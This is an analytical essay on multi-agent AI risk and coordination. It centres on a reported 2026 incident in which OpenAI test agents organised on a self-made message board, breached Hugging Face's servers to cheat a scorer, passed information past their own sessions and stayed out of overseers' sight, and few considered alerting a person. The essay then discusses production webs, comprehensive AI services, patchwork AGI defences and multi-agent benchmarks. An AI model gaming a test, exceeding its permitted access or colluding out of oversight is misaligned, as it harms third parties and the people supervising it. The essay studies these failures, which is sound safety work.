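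Even so, it was never in charge of the whole board. It sent roughly a fifth of all assignments on the first day, about a twentieth by the third, and around a tenth over the periods when it was active. It was also not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a search for information about the scorer. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work. An agent called JAN183411 got further into the systems that afternoon, and began with another agent, LILY, to assign agents to different "lanes" of the attack.

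Most agents joined the attack without waiting for an assignment. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, more than 90 per cent took part. Among 100 that joined around the busiest time, only 25 had an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. Some agents did lead, but they had authority only because others did as they asked.

The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from changing something, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. In a less careful case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead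 when nobody replied. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally gave an instruction in another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them.

This was much of what an engineer would have had to build for a coordinator. The agents built it within five days while doing other work, but it often failed. They overwrote each other's files and duplicated experiments, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

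### What the group could do that one agent could not

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. With a message board, an agent about to finish could arrange for a message to reach the others after it stopped. The agent gained nothing by this and risked spoiling its own result. Several agents tried this and failed, but on 11 July one of these messages showed the start of the command that ran the scorer. A single agent could not have learned this from its own run, however capable it was.

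A group can also survive experiments that would put an end to a lone system. In one case an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it, and then went silent. Within about ten minutes the others were warning everybody not to repeat the test. Hellström and Bensch's system faces the consequences itself when it tries a bribe that leads to a police investigation, whereas this group lost one member out of hundreds and kept what it had learned. Some agents acted as recruiters who looked for others with little computing time left and pressed them to take such risks. One recruit was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

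Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But in the period they studied, the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

It is also unclear how much the attack depended on having many agents. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and went from initial access to control over large parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of break-ins to a single agent, though agents in the attack were using passwords and techniques that others had posted. A capable agent with the same time and starting information might have achieved much of this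 alone. The group's clearest advantage was in finding that information and sharing it among all the agents.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of the same 100 agents, allowing several reasons for each. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking passwords or other shared resources, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The main reason was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

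The two accounts may be closer than they look, because an agent searching for old records could have been after either the answers or hints about the scoring. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over anyone, so the attack is a case of serious harm within one domain, computer security. But it is uncomfortable that such a narrow aim led two-thirds of them to want passwords and other resources they had no immediate use for.

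The exact numbers also make the classification look more reliable than it is. The investigators did not have time to check it in detail, and they did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often sided with the agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also decided which dates they could investigate.

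Unlike the trading programs of 2010, the agents of 2026 could recognise that something was wrong. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." For agents like that one, the attack reinforced itself somewhat as the selling had in 2010, since each agent that joined gave the next another reason to join. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of them tried.

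Occasionally an objection did work. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher from an account the group had broken into, requesting access to a private set of data. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first obeyed, although both were breaking into computer systems at the time. The agents could draw on general understanding throughout the attack, but it prevented very little.

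At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Those that stopped included all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The fall is not good evidence that the group depended on its leaders, because so many ordinary members stopped too. By 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator, which suggests that the role was easy to refill.

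Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out that day. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until 20 July. A security alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board of the same kind, but they decided they did not need to stop the test, and the incident managers did not understand what the agents' messages meant. Each agent had people in charge of it, but nobody supervised the group because almost nobody knew it existed.

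### Companies that drift out of human control

The crash took minutes and the attack took days. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a process of this kind that takes years. "Multipolar" here means that many AI systems share power and none dominates.

In Critch's story, software companies sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing find it faster to deal with each other than with people. Together they form what he calls a "production web", which can supply everything it needs. It replaces nearly all its workers, who receive generous pensions.

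For a long time people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators cannot follow the companies' transactions, and courts cannot identify harm to consumers. Even board members are unsure whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them satisfied. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can no longer stop them. The companies gradually use up what people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

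No system in this story plans to take over. Critch calls the cause a "robust agent-agnostic process", which means the outcome does not depend on which systems bring it about. If one company slowed down to let people check its decisions, a competitor would take its customers. He also told a version in which companies automate engineering before management, and it ends the same way.

Most of the story does not depend on premise 2, because the companies do not have to outdo people who resist them. People hand over one job at a time, each for a sensible reason, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* left navigation to their instruments. But the story does not show that specialist systems could take over in this way, because a program that can run a whole company is already fairly general, even if the production web as a whole has abilities that none of its members has (a possibility known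 as patchwork AGI).

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the assistants do not serve the goals of their users and owners, who presumably want to go on living. She argued that the disaster would not have happened if each assistant had served those goals, so the story gives no reason to think that groups of systems need a different kind of research. Critch asked which decision showed that a system had acted against its owner. An owner may well want to automate a department or switch to a faster supplier, and the story consists mostly of decisions like these.

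The flash crash partly supports both Critch and Kosoy. The fund company's program did what the company had told it to do, as Critch would expect. But the company presumably did not want to sell its contracts into a collapsing market. Kosoy would say that a program that served the company's interests, and not just its instruction, would have slowed down when the price fell. The attack on Hugging Face fits Kosoy's reply better. The instructions for ExploitGym told each agent to use only the specified flaw, so any agent that looked for another way to pass was misaligned before it read any messages. The board mostly increased what such agents could do.

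Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent harm if the owners' interests conflict. Suppose that each of 100 companies can save $2 million a year by ending human review of its AI's decisions. Each company that does so makes a general breakdown a little more likely, at an expected cost of $0.1 million a year to each of the 100. Whatever the others do, a company gains $1.9 million a year by dropping the reviews. But if all of them drop the reviews, each saves $2 million and loses $10 million. Assistants that served their owners perfectly might therefore all recommend dropping the reviews, which would leave every company $8 million a year worse off.

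Kosoy accepted that systems aligned with different users might interact in a way that is bad for all those users, and that aligned systems might have to compete with misaligned ones already in use. A good assistant would point out that the companies need an agreement to keep the reviews, but it could not make the other 99 sign or honour one.

Public authorities can sometimes impose such a limit. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares, which did not require anyone to make the trading programs more intelligent or better aligned. A pause works for shares because people can manage without trading for a few minutes. It would be much harder to impose on companies that supply food and electricity, and there is no obvious moment to impose it in Critch's story.

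## General ability from many services

In Critch's story, the automated companies together become able to do almost anything, though nobody set out to build a general intelligence. Two proposals describe this kind of combination as a likely route to AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could build general ability out of many separate services, and that this would be safer than putting it all into one system. A group at Google DeepMind thinks general ability might appear unnoticed in a network of agents, and wants safeguards ready in advance.

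### Drexler's comprehensive services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described AI in terms of services, meaning what it does for people or other programs. A typical service has a limited task, limited resources and limited time. His main example is a translation program, which takes in a text, produces another and stops. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and translate better than any person, but it would still only translate. A specialised system in this sense can draw on a great deal of knowledge from outside its own field, unlike the programs Bundy described.

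Drexler called the whole collection "comprehensive AI services" because one of the services is making new ones. When a customer wants something that no existing service can do, development services interpret the request, ask questions, propose designs, build and test a system, and improve it after release. Each step is also a bounded task that a different program can do. AI researchers already automate parts of their work, and Drexler expected them to continue until little was left to automate. AI would then improve AI very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

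The forum writer who proposed joining ChatGPT to Stockfish thought the dangerous exception was a governor that could build its own modules. Drexler thought the ability to build services could be safe if no single system had it.

Drexler also thought that a collection able to develop any service on request would itself be general artificial intelligence. Bundy was reassured because he doubted that specialists could add up to general ability. Drexler expected them to, but thought that people could still decide what to do with it.

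### How a task would find its service

Drexler imagined every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. Neural networks already turn pictures, sentences and products into lists of numbers that behave like positions in such a space. If q is the list for a task and k the list for a service, a program can measure how well they match by their cosine similarity:

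cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

Suppose each list has only two numbers. A request is at (0.6, 0.8), a translation service at (0.8, 0.6) and a chess service at (1, 0). The request scores 0.96 with the translation service and 0.6 with the chess service, so it goes to the translation service. If the best score were only 0.2, the request would probably lie in a gap, and the program could pass it to a development service. Real lists can have thousands of numbers, and the retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from billions of options. TRINITY, the small coordinator from Sakana AI, later chose its workers in much the same way.

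By itself, this is only a very good way to choose a service, and the patient's question about the snowstorm would still need more than one. Two tasks can also lie close together but differ in the one way that matters, such as translating a contract and adapting it to another country's law.

Drexler left such cases to higher-level services that divide up tasks and coordinate narrower services. He argued that what a coordinator needs to know has only limited overlap with what the specialists know. Running a chemical plant takes organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but people learn these subjects separately and do most of the daily work separately. Like the bridge manager, the plant's coordinator can leave most of the chemistry to the chemists. This is a good argument that a coordinator can do without most specialist knowledge, but it is weaker against premise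 4, which is about the ability to judge unfamiliar situations, because a coordinator who knows little chemistry may still need plenty of that ability.

### Why he thought services would be safer

Developers can test each service separately and reuse the ones that work. They can also decide what information a service receives, how much computing time it gets and whether it retains anything afterwards. Independent services can check each other's proposals. Drexler thought such checks would be harder with several AGIs that had come to share the same knowledge and aims.

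Drexler considered a standard worry about AGI, that a system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that no sensible person would organise medical research as one task. Separate services would model cells, run experiments, compare proposals and manage budgets. Regulators, doctors and patients would keep their present roles, partly because the law requires it, and AI could help by predicting which parts of a plan people would object to.

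Drexler also thought that training a system hard for one task would make it narrower, since effort spent on anything else is wasted. The components of a well-optimised development system, he wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against this, because each had a bounded task, and such a task limits what a system does only if the system stops when it fails at it.

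Drexler accepted that services could be harmful. Somebody could use them to build an unrestricted agent, criminals could exploit them, and companies could make products that harm the people who enjoy them. Services might also interact so that together they behave like an agent nobody designed. Drexler thought this last possibility needed further study, and that agents built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, would be particularly difficult to deal with.

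### Whether people would build agents instead

Richard Ngo's main doubt in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) is that it is hard to ensure that a powerful service is safe on its own, but also hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote and drew on much else that he knew. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. This is close to Fodor's point about relevance.

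Ngo accepted that an AGI might consist of modules. He objected to designs in which people must specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, because systems that learn their own internal structure had usually outperformed those that people structured by hand. Cicero shows a drawback of structuring a system by hand, since it could plan only what its hand-made intents covered.

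Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities, so that building those abilities once, in one system, would be more efficient. Language models have largely confirmed this. Drexler had found it hard to imagine what it "could even mean" for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge, but by 2026 single models covered a great deal of that knowledge. Drexler's proposal can partly accommodate this, because one broad model can provide many services, each with its own limits on time, memory and access, but only those limits would then keep the system narrow.

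Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a related idea, that AI could safely be a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as Google Maps does. Drexler's services may include agents, so the essay only partly applies to his proposal. Branwen's economic argument is that people want results rather than advice, such as arriving somewhere without having to drive. People also slow the process down. If a person's part takes a share *a* of the total time, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most 1/*a* times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the decision.

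In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude worked for up to four hours, and then a person took up to ten minutes to approve the next step. If a faster model did the same four hours of work in 2.4 minutes, a ten-minute approval would take up about four-fifths of the total time. So there is more to gain from removing the person as AI gets better.

Branwen's chess example suggests that people may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", each team combines people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, even misplaced clicks.

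Branwen also argued that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside programs to use. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The argument is about performance, and doesn't establish that the agent will hold back when people want it to.

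Drexler answered the pressure for speed by separating tactics from strategy. He expected people to hand over to AI the tasks that need a fast response, such as missile guidance and financial trading. Strategy depends more on quality than on speed. A government, for example, can spend years on a nuclear strategy that provides for an immediate response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and leaders tend to keep their authority if they can.

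The flash crash illustrates a risk of this division. The fund company had time to choose its selling rule, but the program then followed it under conditions its owners had not foreseen. Ngo doubted that people would keep making even the strategic decisions. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice. Its owners might then merge the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

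Ngo's objection about the coordinator applies most directly to premise 4. He thought the coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world to combine modules well on new tasks, and that it would be hard to keep bounded because it would have to follow complex plans for a long time. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services. They would then disagree only about how well such a divided coordinator could compete, which an experiment can at least begin to answer.

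### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler described a way of building AI that people could choose, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe something similar that might happen without anyone choosing it. They think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall short of AGI but pass tasks to one another and together cover what people can do.

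The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI systems, which could solve some problems at the level of a doctoral student and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Agents also differ in the tools they can use and in the software around the model. Developers usually design that software for one field, and it may make the agent worse at others. The result is a population of agents with complementary skills.

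Cost is the main reason to expect this specialisation to last. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often buy something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a specialist charges c and succeeds with probability p, and a general model charges F and always succeeds. A customer who tries the specialist first, and pays for the general model only after a failure, spends on average

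c + (1 − p)F.

Suppose a specialist charges 10 cents and succeeds four times in five, and a general model charges $1. A customer who tries the specialist first, and uses the general model when it fails, pays 30 cents on average. If the general model's price falls to 12 cents, the average is 12.4 cents, so going straight to the general model is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper. By this calculation, a slightly lower price does not make the specialist worth trying first if it fails more often than the general model. The customer also has to notice when the specialist has failed, and checking for this may cost more than using either model.

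Shared protocols make it easier to connect agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a standard way to reach data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to work with each other. Without such standards, engineers have to write a new connection for nearly every pair of systems. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 agents, but with a common protocol each agent needs only one connection. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

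### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

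This is a chain with a coordinator. It is less impressive than it sounds because Agent A might be able to do the whole job itself if it had access to a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code.

Agent A also has the hardest part: judging which facts matter. Suppose the company sold its largest division in March. Agent C correctly reports that revenue has halved, and agent D correctly calculates a steep decline. Agent B found 200 articles, one of which is about the sale. The specialists have all done their jobs, but the report will still mislead its readers unless agent A realises that this article explains the figures.

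Tomašev and colleagues think a network might become a patchwork AGI gradually, as agents add skills. It might also happen suddenly, if someone introduced a coordinator that was better at dividing tasks and finding the right agent for each part. The agents themselves would be unchanged, so testing them individually would not reveal the change in the network. A patchwork AGI could even form without a central coordinator, if agents can find each other in a directory and ask or pay for help.

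The network might also include people. If it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as laboratory work or expert advice, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This would reverse the arrangement Bundy expected, since people would be among the specialists.

### How anyone would notice

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of services has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. Another sign would be what they call an "intelligence core", a stable group within the network whose members exchange a lot of information. A sudden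 jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group was also acquiring resources. They also recommend watching the trend, because there may be no clear moment when the network becomes general.

The pattern of messages is the most practical of these signs. The traffic on the message board in July 2026 would have stood out to anyone tracking communication between OpenAI's agents. It is much harder to establish that no agent in the group could have solved a problem alone, because someone has to test each agent on the problem with the same tools, information and computing time as the group had.

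### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, on the assumption that any one of them may fail.

*Market design* sets the rules under which agents deal with each other. The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with controls on everything that enters or leaves. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit before taking on high-risk work. Automatic pauses would stop chain reactions, as the safeguard in Chicago did in 2010. Agents would also pay for burdens they place on others. For example, an agent adding text to a shared database would pay a high fee if the text was 95 per cent redundant, because clutter makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.

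*Baseline safety* sets the requirements each agent must meet before it may enter. For instance, the agent must resist malicious instructions and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping an agent must also stop any work it has passed on to others.

*Monitoring* combines human inspectors, automatic surveillance, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses, and tools for tracing an accident back through a long chain of agents. Some alarm thresholds would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

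*Regulation* comes from outside the market. It includes legal liability for groups of agents, modelled on company law, as well as insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate, and international agreements.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a market is useful only if it can affect the world, but that every gate that lets it do so is also a possible escape route. Human checks at the gates may also fail if there are too many requests to review. Stricter safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified safety.

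The four layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses one threat in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one threat in 50 exploits a weakness that all four share, about one in 50 gets through. Shared weaknesses are quite likely, because AI would do much of the checking and many agents may be copies of one model. Copies may overlook the same things, although Tomašev and colleagues count shared models as an advantage for coordination.

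The market layer also needs an operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met on a message board they had set up themselves, where no operator could charge fees or pause trading. The proposal works better for a network that a company or government controls than for one that forms spontaneously, which is the kind that makes the hypothesis worrying.

### Prices as a coordinator

The idea that a network could coordinate itself through a market is much older than AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central planning on the grounds that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and no planner could collect all of it and keep it up to date.

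Hayek's example was tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises too, and the people who use it also adjust. Hardly any of them need to know what happened to the tin. Prices coordinate them without anyone assigning the work or comparing the results.

Hayek assumed capable traders, so his market is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears. It can work without general understanding at the centre because every trader has some. When tin becomes expensive, for example, a food company has to work out whether another coating would spoil the food or make the cans leak. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to "the man on the spot" because that person understands the local circumstances.

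Traders may need very little intelligence in a simple enough market. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) had programs make random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. The programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. But Gode and Sunder had told each program what every unit was worth to it, and working that out is most of the food company's problem.

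Prices also leave out any harm that nobody has to pay for. A network of agents could respond perfectly to prices and still use up the farmland and drinking water in Critch's story. The fees that Tomašev and colleagues propose would correct this, but someone has to estimate the harm before setting a fee, so some of the understanding would again have to be held centrally.

### Teams of agents compared with single agents

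A comparison of teams with single agents is fair only if both have the same tools and about the same amount of computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) came close to a fair comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 180 combinations of task, language model and design. One design was a single agent, and four were teams in which the agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, discussed the work with each other, or both reported to a coordinator and discussed the work.

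The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can divide the work much as Tomašev and colleagues imagined, teams with a coordinator scored 80.9 per cent higher than a single agent. In web search, teams whose agents discussed the work did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator did about the same as one. On a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

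In that task, players craft objects in a fixed order, and each step uses up materials that later steps may need, so every agent involved has to know the current state. A single agent already has this information, while a team has to use part of its limited computation to share it. As in any chain without checks, losing one fact in a handover can spoil the result. In a financial analysis, by contrast, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs, and a mistake in one part need not ruin the other. These results support Ngo's point that some tasks can't be divided, and Drexler's point that others divide very well.

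Kim and colleagues also measured how much teams of agents amplified errors compared with a single agent. Teams of independent agents amplified them 17.2 times, because nobody checked the work before combining it. Teams with a coordinator to check the work amplified them 4.4 times.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records from seven popular systems and identifies 14 kinds of failure, grouped into poor design, poor cooperation and poor checking. In one case, an agent knew that a username had to be a phone number but did not tell the agent in charge, which kept trying to log in with the wrong one. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program. The checking agent made sure that the code would compile but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess, although they are clear enough to make this easy to check.

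Cemri and colleagues thought better models alone would not remove all these failures, since an organisation of capable people can also fail if it is badly structured. However, the agents in both studies were mostly general language models in different roles, so the studies tested division of labour more than the combination of true specialists. True specialists might gain more from working together because each could do less alone.

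A team may also do better simply because it does more work. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a team of Claude models scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single one on the company's own research test. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate browsing test, token use explained most of the difference in performance. Anthropic also found that teams were a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context, such as most programming.

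### Whether better models make a patchwork less likely

Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models then failed at software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models now manage much longer tasks, which removes some of the reasons for a team. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent already succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. Their statistical model explained only about half of the variation in results, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But Gao, Li and colleagues also found that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve (*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?*, 2025). Sakana AI's Conductor likewise had a much smaller lead when its workers could reason at length.

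General ability is therefore less likely than before to appear first in a network of narrow agents. Networks themselves are no less likely, because there are other reasons to build them. A hospital will not give an outside agent all its records, however capable the agent is, so the agent has to deal with one that has access. Many agents can search in parallel faster than one. Better models also make better coordinators and can repair connections that older models could not. The most likely network is now made up of fairly general agents that differ in what they know, own and are allowed to do. Tomašev and colleagues intend their defences for this case too. Such a network is more dangerous than one of narrow agents, because any member could take over as coordinator.

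### What the European code requires

Companies mostly test models one at a time, and so far the law has mostly taken the same approach. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a partial exception. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is one of these. Companies that sign have to assess whether such a model could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control.

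The code requires a company assessing a model to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around the model and the computing power available to it. The tests should give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. The code's list of things that can make a model dangerous includes access to tools (including other AI models) and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

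These rules would cover agent A in the financial example if its developer could foresee that customers would connect it to agents like B, C and D. They work less well for a patchwork of agents from different companies, because each company answers for its own model and the company behind agent C may not know what the other three are doing. A small specialist may fall outside the chapter, even if it supplies the one skill that a dangerous combination would otherwise lack. Each company also has to decide which combinations are foreseeable. In July 2026 OpenAI expected its agents to work alone, so testing one agent with its tools would have seemed realistic but would have missed what the agents did together.
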